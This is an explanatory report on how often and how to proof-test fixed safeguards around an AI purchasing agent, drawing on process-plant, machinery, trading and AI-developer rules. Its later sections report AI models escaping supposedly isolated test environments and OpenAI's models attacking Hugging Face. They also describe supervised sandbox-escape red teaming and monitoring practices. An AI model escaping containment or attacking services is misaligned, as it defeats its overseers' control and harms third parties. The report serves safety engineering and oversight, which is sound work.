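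With the full test alone, the average PFD is 0.032. Adding partial stroking every three months lowers it to 0.015, but even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because the failures they miss can go undetected for up to four years, until the next full test. Most of that remaining PFD comes from unknown failures, to which HSE assigns six times the rate of the one known failure that partial stroking misses. Partial stroking has 56% coverage for this valve, but the figure would have been 90% if unknown failures had been left out.

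HSE points out that even the least frequent of the tests should come more often than demands, so demands on this valve should come much less often than once in four years.

The agent's stop switch is well suited to partial tests. Once a month, the company could connect the switch to a second, idle copy of the agent and press the button. This would reveal a dirty contact or an expired access token without interrupting any orders. It would not show whether the switch can end forty tasks at once, or whether it still has the right credentials for the real agent. A full test on a Sunday every three months would check both.

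Partial tests of different sections can also add up to a full test, but Control Global says they must overlap. Suppose one technician presses the button and measures a signal where the cable leaves the workshop, and another types a stop command into the program that ends the tasks. Both tests pass, but neither has tested the cable between the workshop and the program. The first test should continue until the program records the signal, and the second should start with that signal. Control Global still recommends an end-to-end test at the beginning and further ones during maintenance shutdowns.

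### Failures caused by the test

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank had a switch that should have stopped the delivery. The official investigation report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011), found that the way people tested this switch had left it inoperable.

The switch worked independently of the tank's ordinary gauge. If the petrol rose too high, the tank's floating lid would lift a weight, the weight would raise a magnet, and the magnet would set off the alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. Testers could raise the magnet by hand with a lever. In normal operation the lever had to be horizontal, and a padlock was meant to hold it there. The lever could also drop to a lower position, which served a purpose only in switches that detect low levels. On this tank, the lower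 position disabled the switch.

Nobody at the company that installed and maintained the switch appears to have known this. Its staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After the periodic tests they left the lever either in the lower position or free to fall into it. On the night of the accident, the gauge stuck at 3:05 and the switch did not work. The tank had begun to overflow by 5:37, and a cloud of vapour exploded shortly after 6:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

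The safeguard could pass every test, because the alarm responded when the technician raised the lever and the safeguard became disabled only afterwards. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, notes that maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, while operating staff said it did not. Repeating the test would not have helped, since the technician would have had to move the lever again. Someone needed to check the lever's position after the test, and to know which position was safe. The test was also partial, because it began at the magnet and so did not show whether the lid would lift the weight.

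The manufacturer later added a pin that keeps the lever from dropping below the horizontal. The software equivalent is a test mode that ends automatically after fifteen minutes. Having no test mode is better still, as in the September test, where the allowlist stayed on throughout. If a bypass is unavoidable, IEC 61511, as Control Global quotes it, requires other measures to keep the operation safe during the bypass. At the purchasing company, a person could approve every order until a colleague has confirmed that the safeguard is back on.

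Tests can also do harm when someone makes an exception for them. Suppose the engineer on duty, annoyed by the quarterly alert, sets the gateway to block the test server without raising an alert. That server now has its own rule, so if the allowlist later fails, the gateway will still block it and every test will pass, even though the rest of the internet is reachable. Changing the server's address periodically guards against this. It is just as bad for the filter to let through any message marked as a test, because an attacker who learns the mark can add it to a message with real account numbers, much as the worm hid behind the EICAR text.

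The last danger is that the test has real effects. A tester should plan as if the safeguard had already failed, since the test is meant to detect that failure. If the payment limit no longer works, the test order will go through, so it should go to a dummy supplier rather than a real one. A working safeguard can have side effects too. EICAR warns that a scanner may lock the test file away so firmly that the user can't delete it, a problem the institute gets many emails about. A gateway might likewise suspend the agent's account after three forbidden requests in a row. And if the stop switch ends a task between the agent sending an order and recording it, the agent may order the same drill bits again when it restarts. The tester should therefore compare the open orders with the suppliers' confirmations before the queue restarts.

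## What counts as a pass, and how much degradation is acceptable?

In the September test, the tester could easily recognise a pass because the random code either appeared in the test server's log or didn't. Other results are harder to judge. If the stop switch takes 26 seconds to halt the agent, or the filter catches 494 of 500 account numbers, someone has to decide whether that is good enough. The rules for deciding come from process plants, and the arithmetic comes from ordinary statistics. Their application to AI safeguards rests on reasoning, and the purchasing agent's figures are invented.

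### From the requirement to the criterion

In their lecture slides *Testing and Maintenance*, Lundteigen and Rausand define a test as running a function to confirm that it meets its safety requirement specification, the document that states what the function must do. A pass criterion is therefore a requirement expressed as something a tester can observe. Green and Bell want every test procedure to state the expected action, the point at which the equipment should act, the tolerance around that point and the expected response time.

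The purchasing company might require its order system to reject every order above 5,000 euros before it reaches a supplier. The test therefore uses orders for 5,001 and 4,999 euros, and only the smaller one may reach the dummy supplier. A pressure switch needs some tolerance around its set point because instruments vary, but a computer can compare two amounts exactly, so the payment limit needs none.

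The figure in the test has to come from the approved requirement, not the current configuration. A software team with no written requirement may write a test script that looks up the live payment limit and sends an order one euro above it. After the manager raised the limit to 40,000 euros for the lathe, that script would have sent an order for 40,001 euros. The order would have been blocked and the script would have recorded a pass.

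A safeguard's time limit depends on how quickly harm builds up. Suppose a malfunctioning agent can place one order every ten seconds, each for up to 5,000 euros, and the company can bear at most 50,000 euros of unwanted orders after someone presses the stop button. That allows ten orders, or 100 seconds. The company sets the limit at 60 seconds, because the agent may have more tasks running in an emergency than during a test. A message does its harm as soon as it leaves, so the account-number filter passes if no message leaves without a decision, however long the decision takes.

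The criterion also has to cover each part that should act. Lundteigen and Rausand describe shutdown valves that two separate systems can close, each through its own solenoid valve. When a shutdown valve closes, it isn't always clear whether both solenoid valves responded or only one. The agent's stop switch has the same ambiguity, because it withdraws the credentials and ends the running tasks, and either action alone would stop new orders. A pass should require that the order system refuses the old credentials and that no task is still running.

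### When one changed result is a finding

Each test request for the allowlist and the payment limit has one right outcome, and a single wrong outcome fails the test. The company can test the filter in the same way by saving 500 messages with the filter's verdict on each and resending them every quarter. A fixed filter with the same configuration should return the same 500 verdicts.

If one verdict changes, sampling error can't explain it. The filter, its environment or the way the test ran has changed, and the company should find out what happened. For example, an update to a text library may have changed how the pattern treats an unusual kind of space. The company has to compare verdicts message by message, because a filter that blocked 497 messages in both September and December may still have started to miss one message and catch another.

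Some safeguards depend on what happened earlier. A daily spending limit will rightly block an order in the afternoon that it allowed in the morning, so the tester has to start from the same state each time. But a verdict that changes with the load on the filter suggests that the filter is timing out, which is a fault even if it blocks the message on the next attempt.

An unexplained failure should stand even if the next attempt succeeds. Testers often want to repeat a failed test in case it was a fluke, but accepting the second result makes a real fault easier to miss. Suppose the company's gateway runs on four servers that share the traffic at random, and one still has old rules that let everything through. A single forbidden request has a 75% chance of reaching one of the other three and being blocked, which counts as a pass. If the company also accepts a pass on a second attempt, the chance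 of passing rises to 94%. The tester would need eleven requests for a 95% chance of reaching the faulty server at least once, so sending one request to each server is better.

### How many misses to allow on new messages

A saved set of messages becomes a worse test over time. The agent's new model may format account numbers differently, and programmers who repair the filter after each failure gradually fit it to the saved messages. After a few years the filter may catch all 500 and still miss many new ones. The expected verdicts can also become wrong. If the company approves a thirteenth supplier, a test that requires the gateway to block that supplier's website will fail although nothing is broken. Someone other than the tester should approve any correction to an expected verdict, with a reason, before the next test.

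The company therefore needs two test sets. The saved set shows whether anything has changed. A new set, drawn each quarter from the agent's current messages with dummy account numbers inserted, shows how well the filter works on current traffic. Once used, the new messages can be added to the saved set.

A few misses on new messages may be tolerable. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the filter misses fewer than 2% of them. The earlier bound for tests with no failures extends to this case. The company sets the largest limit on misses that a filter with a true miss rate of 2% would meet less than 5% of the time. In a test of 500 messages, such a filter misses ten on average. It has a 2.8% chance of missing four or fewer and a 6.5% chance of missing five or fewer, so the company may allow four misses.

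The pass limit of four misses in 500 is 0.8%, well below the 2% in the requirement. The gap protects the company against passing a poor filter by chance, but it also means that a good filter will sometimes fail. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% will miss five or more messages out of 500, and so fail, about one time in nine. A filter with a true miss rate of 1%, half of what the requirement allows, will fail 56% of the time.

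| New messages | Misses allowed | Chance of failing if the true miss rate is 0.5% | Chance of failing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 53% | 78% |
| 500 | 4 | 11% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 21% |

All three tests support the same claim. The shortest one fails a good filter more than half the time, which wastes repair time and leads staff to ignore failures. Since a script sends the messages, the company should probably send 1,000.

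After a failure, the company should not draw a second set of 500 and count only the better result. A filter that misses 2% would pass at least one of five such tests about 13% of the time. If the company wants to allow a retest, it has to include the retest in the calculation beforehand.

The calculation also assumes that the messages are independent. If a script makes 500 messages from 25 templates, the company may learn little more than it would from 25 messages. The four permitted misses still need an explanation, because a fixed filter misses messages for a reason. If all four contain account numbers split across two lines, a programmer can fix the filter's pattern even though the filter passed the test.

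A filter can pass this test by blocking everything, so the company also has to measure how many legitimate messages the filter blocks. By the same method, four wrong blocks in 1,000 ordinary messages support a claim that the true rate of wrong blocks is below 1%. The company should run both tests after every repair. For example, changing the filter to match any twenty digits would catch more account numbers, but it might also block emails that list several order numbers in a row.

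Availability needs a tolerance too. A fail-open filter lets messages through when it times out, so the share of timeouts adds directly to the chance of a miss. With a target PFD of 0.01, timeouts on 1% of the messages that contain account numbers would use up the whole allowance. A fail-closed filter blocks messages when it times out, so the company can set the tolerance by how much delay its staff will accept.

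### When a real demand can replace a test

If the payment limit stops a real order in November, the company may wonder whether it still needs the test in December. Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes how a large chemical works in Runcorn, England, handles this for equipment that makes only a modest contribution to safety. If a simple alarm or a trip with one input and one output worked when a real event called for it in, say, the past twelve months, engineers there may count that as a test.

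A pass requires evidence that the whole system worked, such as a valve closing or a flow dropping to zero. For a measured quantity such as pressure, it also requires an independent reading to show that the system acted at the right setting. Under that rule, a blocked order for 5,200 euros would be useful evidence about a payment limit set just below that amount, but a blocked order for 60,000 euros would not, because a limit of 40,000 would also have blocked it.

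The works also exempts these systems from formal testing if demands come more than twice a year, since a demand is then far more likely than a test to reveal a failure. The exemption would be a mistake for the account-number filter, because nobody notices when it misses a message. Its log records only the messages it blocked, so the filter would appear to pass every time.

### Slow drift

Suppose the agent's stop switch took 12 seconds when the company first tested it. The agent gradually takes on more tasks, and at each quarterly test the switch takes 20% longer than at the previous one. Under a rule that allows up to 25% more than the previous result, the switch passes every test. After a year the switch takes 25 seconds, after two years 52 seconds, and one quarter later it exceeds the 60-second limit.

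A Control Global article recommends comparing a valve's test results with its first test as well as with recent ones. No standard limits how much a valve's response time may change, but the article treats steady worsening from test to test as a sign that the valve is losing its safety margin. Green and Bell also ask reviewers to look for drift and slower responses, even when a test is passed.

For the stop switch, the company could keep the 60-second limit and add a warning level at 24 seconds, twice the first result. The switch would exceed the warning level after a year and the limit after two and a quarter years, so the company would have more than a year to find the cause.

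Test results are comparable only if the tests are run under similar conditions. Control Global suggests testing valves at a consistent temperature, because cold weather can increase friction. For the stop switch, the equivalent condition is the number of tasks running when the tester presses the button. If the company permanently doubles the agent's workload, it may need a new baseline, but it should record the reason and keep the old figure. Resetting the baseline after every software update would hide the drift again.

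Settings can drift as well. If the company adds one approved address to the allowlist each quarter, the list grows from thirteen addresses to twenty-five in three years, but comparing each version with the previous one shows only a one-line change. Once a year, somebody should check every address against the list's original purpose, which was to let the agent reach current suppliers and the order system.

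### Running with a degraded safeguard

A failed test doesn't always mean that the agent has to stop. The response should depend on how much protection is left and on what could happen before the repair. The company might agree on these responses in advance:

| Finding | What happens to the agent | Deadline | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stop switch takes 26 seconds; the limit is 60 | It keeps running, and an engineer logs the result and looks for the cause | Next test | Engineer in charge of the switch |
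| The gateway blocks the request but its alert reaches nobody | It keeps running, and someone reads the gateway's log every day | Two days | Head of IT |
| The filter misses 7 of 500 new messages; the limit is 4 | It keeps running, but a person approves every outgoing message | One week | Manager responsible for data protection |
| A forbidden request leaves the network, or an order for 5,001 euros goes through | It stops at once | Until the repair passes a full test | Nobody |

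The deadlines matter because the PFD calculation, as HSE explains, typically assumes that someone repairs each failure within a specified time. The allowlist's average PFD of 0.0048 with weekly tests assumed immediate repair. The allowlist fails once every two years, so if the company leaves the agent running during each two-week repair, the allowlist is out of action for an extra week a year on average. That adds 0.019 to the PFD, four times the 0.0048 that comes from failures the tests have not yet found.

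A manager can turn the target into a time allowance. A PFD of 0.01 corresponds to about 3.7 days a year without protection, so allowing the system to run unprotected for two weeks uses up almost four years' allowance. If forbidden attempts average two a year, there is also a 7% chance that one gets through during those two weeks.

A substitute protection makes the allowance last longer. If a person checks each new connection and misses one forbidden address in ten, two weeks use up only 1.4 days of it. But the substitute has to be something people can keep doing. The agent places about forty orders a day, and at three minutes each, approving them takes two hours. A busy manager may soon approve them without looking, so the company should occasionally insert a forbidden order to check that the manager still reads them. The substitute must also not share the original safeguard's fault. A second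 filter that uses the same pattern would miss the same account numbers.

The person who accepts the risk should answer for the possible harm and should not be the one whose orders are late. For a data leak, that rules out the workshop manager. Testers should not decide alone either, since they may have no power to stop the agent. Green and Bell want the results reviewed by a representative of the operating company with enough authority to order remedial action.

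Each acceptance needs a written reason, a substitute and an end date. Otherwise a temporary permission can become permanent, as the bypass of 10 March nearly did. The company can enforce the end date by giving the agent credentials that expire that day, so the agent stops unless someone renews them. A second extension should need a more senior signature than the first.

### What the record must hold

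The record has to show that the company chose the criterion before the test. Suppose the filter misses five of 500 messages, one more than the criterion allows. The tester decides that no supplier would receive an email as odd as the fifth and removes it from the set, which turns a fail into a pass. Even if the tester is right about that email, nobody looks for odd messages among the 495 that the filter caught, so removing only missed ones makes the filter seem better than it is. Testers should remove messages only before the test.

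Green and Bell list what a plant should write down: who ran the test and when, which equipment they used, the as-found and as-left results, whether the function passed, what anyone did to restore it, any retest, and whether the function would have worked on a real demand. For software, the record also needs the version of everything that could affect the result. A record of the December filter test might contain the following, along with the names of the tester and the reviewer:

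| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | No more than 4 misses in 500 new messages (approval dated 10 November) |
| Versions | Filter pattern, mail software, agent's model, test script, message set |
| As-found result | 23 misses, all with Austrian account numbers: fail |
| Effect on a real demand | German numbers blocked, Austrian numbers missed |
| Deviations | 40 messages went out an hour late because the test mailbox was full |
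| Repair | New pattern that includes Austrian numbers |
| As-left result | 3 misses in 1,000 new messages (limit 12); expected verdict on all 500 saved messages |

For the entry about a real demand, Green and Bell distinguish a function that would not have acted at all from one that would have acted too late, too early or at the wrong setting. They also ask whether a person had disabled it. A limit set at 40,000 euros and a limit that someone has switched off both fail the test with 5,001 euros, but they leave the company with very different exposure and need different repairs. Lundteigen and Rausand want the test procedure to explain how to report each type of failure, so that it goes in the right list for later analysis.

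Control Global suggests that technicians initial each step as they complete it and that a supervisor and someone from operations sign the finished record. The article also warns that technicians may be tempted to skip steps if there is too much detail. A script can log most of the fields automatically, so the tester has time to write up the deviations and the explanation.

Industrial failure records can fall short. For petroleum installations, *Standardised Failure Reporting and Classification of Failures of Safety Instrumented Systems* describes considerable manual work to extract and interpret maintenance and failure data from several separate systems, and there are often concerns about whether the data are adequate and of good quality. Failure reports may lack the details needed to tell a silent failure from a harmless one, in which case engineers have to search event logs or ask the technicians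 what happened. Control Global recommends HSE's research report CRR 428/2002, an early reference on proof testing in chemical plants, for its information on what British companies do.

Sometimes the list of safeguards is incomplete. Wood's site had counted 4,460 protective systems, and local engineers decided whether to test the 3,200 in the lowest class. An HSE inspector asked the site for a consistent policy and for a count of the low-class systems in each installation. Wood thinks it unlikely that the site had identified all of them. A company with several AI agents could easily have unlisted safeguards too, and its test records would not show that they were missing.

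### What a failed test triggers

After the failed test on 1 June, the company has to find out what its agent did while the network was open. It doesn't yet know that the bypass began on 10 March, so the review has to start from the last passed test, on 1 March. If the agent makes two forbidden attempts a year on average, the chance that it made at least one during the 83-day bypass is about 37%.

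To look for them, the company needs a log of outgoing connections for the whole exposure window. If the gateway keeps its logs for only 30 days, the records for two thirds of the window are gone. The company should therefore keep logs for longer than the test interval, with enough margin to complete the review. A machine other than the one running the allowlist should record them, because someone who switches off the allowlist may also switch off its log.

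The next step is to look for the same fault elsewhere. The engineer may have bypassed other gateways while tracing the connection fault, and other agents may use the gateway already known to be bypassed. A faulty pattern may also exist in every copy of the filter. The company can check these places without waiting for their scheduled tests.

Sometimes the fault is in the test. If a calibration shows that a measuring instrument was wrong, Green and Bell require plants to recheck the equipment tested with it, going back to the last successful test. Suppose the company finds in December that a July update made its test script report "blocked" whenever the test server was unreachable. Every pass the script has reported since July is in doubt, for every safeguard it tested. Each safeguard's exposure window reaches back to its last test with the old version, which the company can identify only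 if it recorded the script's version for each test.

A failure is also evidence that the safeguard fails more often than expected, so the test interval may need to be shorter. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) presents methods for updating failure rates and optimising test intervals while a plant is running. Green and Bell calculate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures by the operating time if there have been more than ten failures, and use statistical methods if there have been fewer.

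After a single failure, the company can combine its original assumption of one failure every two years with what it has seen, by treating the assumption as if it were real experience. Adding one failure in the first five months gives two failures in about 2.4 years, or 0.83 a year. For a target PFD of 0.01, the test interval then falls from 15 days to about nine. If the allowlist passes every test for the next nineteen months, the estimate returns to 0.5 a year and the interval to 15 days.

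If the company has removed the cause, for instance by making every bypass expire after an hour, it could argue for returning to 15 days sooner. That may be justified if forgotten bypasses were the main danger, but one failure is little evidence of what the next will be. Green and Bell generally revise a plant's failure data only when experience is worse than the original assumption. That practice would also keep the company from extending the interval beyond 15 days after a few years without failures.

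## Who requires such tests, and how often?

The purchasing company set its own three-monthly test schedule and can change it whenever it likes. A chemical plant, a press manufacturer or a trading firm has less freedom, because standards, official guidance or regulations specify when to test. These rules come from other fields, although some would also apply to a machine or a trading program that an AI system controls. The guidance and company practices specific to AI are newer and much less exact about timing.

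### Process plants calculate the interval

IEC 61511 bases the test interval on the calculated probability of failure on demand (PFD) and does not set a fixed number of months. The 2016 edition, as Risknowlogy quotes it, also requires that the schedule follow the plant's safety requirement specification and that the calculation describe the system as installed in its operating environment. A plant by the sea therefore can't justify its interval with failure rates measured in a clean, dry laboratory.

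The manufacturer of a valve or sensor may also recommend an interval, often one year, which conflicts with the plant's calculation if that allows two. Risknowlogy's consultant has been an expert witness in several court cases about IEC 61508, but none depended on this question, and he doesn't know how a judge would decide it. He advises following the law first, then the manufacturer's instructions, then the calculation, and always using the most frequent schedule.

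The same order would work for software. If the vendor of the purchasing company's gateway recommended a monthly test, the company would still test every 15 days, because by its own calculation a PFD of 0.01 requires more frequent testing.

### Machinery rules give minimum frequencies

Many machines have a movable guard with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers who open the guard several times a shift test the switch through ordinary use, but if they open it only once a year for maintenance, a fault can stay hidden all year.

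Collier's article *EN ISO 14119:2013, the standard for guard interlocking devices* (2013) gives the minimum test frequencies for rarely opened guards. Someone has to open and close the guard at least once a month if the interlock must reach performance level e (PL e), and at least once every 12 months for PL d. Performance levels are the machinery counterpart of SILs and run from a to e, with e the strictest. Collier works for Pilz, which sells interlocks, and his article covers the 2013 edition of the standard. Machine builders can find the current figures in the third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Interlocking devices associated with guards* (2024).

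The test matters even for an interlock with two contacts, either of which can stop the machine. If one contact welds shut, the other still works and nobody notices anything until the guard opens. The monthly test is meant to find the first fault before a second one removes the protection. Monthly tests make the average probability of failure on demand 144 times lower than yearly tests do, according to the formula for two independent layers, λ²T²/3, where λ is the failure rate of each layer and T is the time between tests. For faults that disable both contacts at once, monthly tests make it only 12 times lower.

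*Maintenance*, a chapter from an equipment manual, reports the same two intervals for two-channel systems with relays, emergency stop buttons and similar parts. It cites a recommendation from Europe's notified bodies, the organisations that EU countries authorise to assess products before sale. The interval depends on the performance level the machine requires, not the level the equipment achieves. A manufacturer that installs a PL e device where only PL d is required can therefore test it once a year.

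These intervals belong to standards for equipment that has to act fairly often. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, from the German statutory accident insurers, explains that this standard for machine controls applies only to functions with more than one demand a year. The forced test therefore covers the months when nobody happens to open the guard. Another machinery standard, IEC 62061, now also has requirements for periodic tests, according to Pilz's *Functional safety*.

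### Tests at every start

For some brakes, the notified bodies recommend tests several times a day. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) cover, among other machines, the servo press brake, which bends sheet metal under a heavy motor-driven ram. If a light curtain protects the operator, the ram has to stop before a hand that breaks the beam can reach it. The machine's own brake therefore needs a test:

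- each time the power comes on;
- each time the operating mode changes;
- after one hour of work in single strokes, or after eight hours in automatic mode.

The sheet's pass criterion is that the test must show that the brake has enough friction. A test with the ram at rest is acceptable only if the manufacturer shows that the brake would also stop a moving ram in time under the worst conditions. The safety control system interprets the result, so the decision doesn't depend on an operator who wants to start work. Under a similar sheet for injection moulding machines, a mould that starts to close when it should open has to stop within 6 millimetres, even with the heaviest load at the highest speed.

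The sheets are general guidance for the notified bodies, and an EU expert group endorsed the two on brakes in April 2026. None of the sheets depends on what kind of program moves the ram, so the brake would presumably need the same tests if an AI system controlled the press.

The timing also suits software, where many failures come from changes. Tests at power-on and mode changes are well timed to catch these failures, and the tests required after a set number of operating hours catch faults that arise in between.

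An ordinary controller may run such tests. *Vertical Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2024), an earlier set of the notified bodies' sheets, covers a simple type of light curtain that has to test itself at power-on and at each reset. A standard industrial computer with no safety rating may run this test, but its software has to check both the "on" and the "off" state, and the machine's user must not be able to tamper with it. Likewise, the purchasing company could run its permitted and forbidden requests from an ordinary scheduler, provided the agent has no permission to edit the script.

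### What happens if nobody runs the test

Collier recommends that a machine's control system enforce the schedule for guard tests by prompting for each test when it is due, checking that it is done, and stopping the machine if someone skips it or the guard fails.

Skipping tests raises the average PFD disproportionately, because it leaves long gaps between tests. If the purchasing company skips one test in ten at random, the average PFD of its allowlist rises by about 22%. If it skips half its tests at random, the average PFD triples. In practice the gaps may be even longer, for instance if the only person who knows how to run the test is on parental leave.

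An alarm from a failed test also has to stay on until someone repairs the right part. Collier describes how it can disappear too early when several guards share one safety relay, the device that watches their contacts:

1. One contact on guard A has welded shut. A worker opens the guard, and the relay detects only one open contact instead of two.
2. The relay stops the machine and refuses to restart it.
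3. The worker closes guard A and tries a few other guards. Guard B works properly and opens both contacts.
4. The relay registers a healthy response, clears the fault and allows a restart, although guard A is still damaged.

Engineers call this fault masking. If workers open more than one of the guards in such a chain about once an hour, then under the rules the relay's diagnostic coverage counts as zero, which limits the whole chain to PL c. Connecting each guard separately or using switches that check themselves solves the problem.

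A company that uses a single "safeguard test" light on its dashboard for several AI agents could miss a failed test. If the allowlist test for one agent fails and the next agent passes its test, the light turns green again. Each safeguard needs its own status, and a failure should clear only when that same safeguard passes.

### Functional safety standards for AI

ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469 has conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment in its scope, but a technical report only gives information and cannot require tests. Its overview of functional safety focuses on safety functions that contain AI or that engineers developed with the help of AI, such as a trained camera system that stops a robot when a person approaches. The report also has a section on supervision functions that keep a system within safe limits, which are similar to fixed safeguards.

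The focus on learned safety functions is understandable because, as TR 5469 notes, mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI technology and some forbid it. Standards have long covered conventional force limits on robot arms, whatever program steers the arm.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to *New Work Item Proposal*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, Part 2 will give guidance on three uses, one of which is a conventional safety function that keeps a system with AI safe. A joint group from ISO/IEC's committee on AI and IEC's subcommittee on functional safety is writing it. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will contain examples. It was a committee draft in spring 2026, and the voting and comment period closed on 11 April. The examples could be a good place to show a proof test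 of a geofence or a speed limit around a learned controller.

Even if the series were finished, it would probably not cover the purchasing agent, because functional safety, as TR 5469 describes it, concerns injury, damage to health or the environment and, in some cases, damage to equipment. A forbidden order for 30,000 euros or an account number sent to the wrong inbox causes none of these harms.

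### Automated trading

Financial regulators have for years dealt with programs that spend money on their own. The European Commission's Regulatory Technical Standard 6 (RTS 6) sets out what investment firms must do if they trade by algorithm. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The duties cover the trading algorithm and the controls around it, so a firm whose algorithm is a trained model would need the same controls as any other algorithmic trading firm.

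Several of these controls closely resemble the purchasing agent's safeguards. A firm has to block orders of unusually large value or volume, orders outside set price limits, and excessive numbers of messages. It also needs a counter that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated employee switches it back on. The purchasing agent has no such counter, and its payment limit would stop one order for 40,000 euros but not ten orders for 4,000 euros each.

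The kill function must be able to cancel some or all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately, at every trading venue. This goes further than the agent's stop switch, which ends running tasks but doesn't cancel orders already placed with suppliers. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the others.

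Under RTS 6, a firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only for that specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception, and a designated person has to authorise it. This rule would have kept the purchasing company from forgetting its payment limit after it bought the lathe, because the manager would have approved one order for 32,000 euros and the limit would have stayed at 5,000.

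Once a year, the firm must assess and validate its trading systems, algorithms, approval procedures and continuity arrangements. The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has an audit department, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. The annual assessment includes testing whether the trading systems and controls, including the order limits and the kill function, can withstand heavy load. One test uses twice the highest number of messages from the past six months, and another uses twice the highest trading volume over the same period.

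A test like this would suit the account-number filter, which fails open when it takes more than two seconds to respond. If the agent sent 120 messages in its busiest hour, a test at 240 messages an hour would show whether the filter still responds in time when business grows, but not what happens if a malfunctioning agent sends 3,000 an hour. For that case, the company should base the test on the agent's maximum sending rate rather than its past traffic.

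The yearly stress test is not quite a proof test, because it must not affect the production environment and a firm will therefore probably run it on a copy. Testing a copy can show that the order limits work under load, but not that someone raised the live limit and forgot to lower it. The people who do the wider yearly validation may find that error if they compare the live settings with the approved ones or send a harmless order that the live system should reject.

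In addition to the yearly tests, RTS 6 requires tests when there is a substantial change to the trading system or its market access. When a trading venue makes a material change, the firm must also repeat its conformance tests, which check that its system works correctly with the venue's. For every material change to its own software, the firm records when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The purchasing company would need a similar record to estimate how many changes a year threaten its allowlist.

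Two further duties cover things that a technical test can easily miss. Real-time monitoring must produce alerts within five seconds, and the firm must periodically test whether people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. A firm that buys its software or outsources its trading systems stays fully responsible for them and needs enough knowledge and documentation to meet the rules. By that standard, a company that buys a hosted filter could not blame the provider for an update the company didn't know about.

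### What AI developers have committed to

After models reached the internet from supposedly closed test environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, published on 31 August 2026, a cyber evaluation should by default run in an isolated environment that can connect only to the model's interface, with the access keys stored outside the environment. Someone should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic has resumed outside evaluations under these practices and says it also follows them internally.

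This comes close to a proof test, because it is repeated for each evaluation and has a clear criterion: any connection other than the permitted one is a failure. Whether it finds every opening depends on how the tester checks the configuration. A single outgoing request would have revealed the direct connection in one of the earlier incidents, but not necessarily the path through stored credentials in another.

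The practices include a second check that might find such a path. Before a run, the evaluators should have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this done without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. This is red teaming, because nobody knows beforehand which path the model will try. A failed escape attempt is weaker evidence than a blocked test request, since a different model might later find a way out.

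One evaluation can also consist of thousands of runs. If the verification takes place on Monday and someone changes a network setting on Wednesday, a two-week evaluation could run for another twelve days with an open connection. Repeating the test request at the start of each run would take very little effort and would shorten that window to a single run. The practices do require continuous monitoring during the evaluation, and if the model leaves its scope, a human must be alerted and the exercise ended.

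Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for programs that run model-written code, and network controls designed so that compromising one program or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. The company was also "investing in automation using our models to test these boundaries continuously against simulated attacks". The announcement gives no date by which this testing would be running, no definition of a pass and no rule for what happens after a failure.

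Under the monitoring requirements, if an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the on-call teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, they are expected to pause the activity. The same deadline could apply to a failed boundary test.

The changes followed an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack, but that the attack had underscored the urgency.

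Both sets of practices are self-reported and mainly protect the places where developers train and test models. Anthropic explicitly exempts customers who use models with the normal safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. It is preparing companion practices for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards. Neither company's practices set a test schedule for a business that connects an ordinary model to its order system.

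### Frameworks and audits

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public safety document under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers severe risks, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The purchasing agent's 5,000-euro limit is far below that scale.

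OpenAI says it secures its models with layered controls, continuous monitoring and independent assessments that "validate effectiveness", but does not say in that description how often the assessments take place. It also refers to SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months. The auditor can look at evidence that a control operated, as well as the written policy. Whether the audit would reveal an open network path depends on which controls the auditor samples.

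*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that outsiders need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist and to detect when they do not. It proposes that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies. The auditors would periodically make a thorough assessment of slow-moving matters such as governance, and a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Automated monitoring would continuously check for changes in configuration and in the behaviour of the model's interface.

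They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions changes. They warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. The same rule would work just as well for proof tests. For example, a pass for the allowlist could be valid only for a specific gateway version and list of tools, and for no more than 15 days. If a developer added a marketplace on day three, the pass would lapse that day.

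### The rules side by side

| Rule or practice | When to test | What counts as a pass | Fixed safeguards around AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511, process plants | As often as the PFD calculation requires | Comes from the plant's requirement specification | Yes, if an AI system controls the plant |
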